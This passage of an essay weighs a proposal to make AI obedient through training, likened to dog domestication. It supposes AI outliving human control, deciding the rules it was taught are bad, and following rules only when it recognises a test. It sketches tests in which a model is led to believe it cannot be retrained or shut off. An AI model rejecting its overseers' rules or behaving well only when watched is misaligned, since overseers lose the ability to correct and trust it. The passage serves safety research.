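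The effects of training might also outlast people's control over AI, just as a dog would keep its temperament for a time after it stopped needing people. But breeders could correct unwanted changes in each new generation of dogs, which people couldn't do with AI they no longer controlled. Versions that didn't behave as trained might then spread faster than those that did.

A more serious difficulty is that the proposal was designed for AI without moral agency. An AI that could run an industrial economy on its own could probably also question the rules people had taught it. If it decided that the rules were good, it would follow them because of its own values, and cooperation would rest on care rather than domestication. An owner's legal responsibility works for dogs because the owner or the police can restrain the dog, but it would be little help if the AI decided that the rules were bad.

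The proposal is therefore most useful for AI that people can still control, and offers much less protection after that. To find out whether trained obedience would last, researchers could teach a model a rule and then lead it to believe that nobody could retrain it or switch it off. They could also train it further for other purposes and check whether it still followed the rule. The tests would have to be hard to recognise, because a model that detected a test might follow the rule only there.
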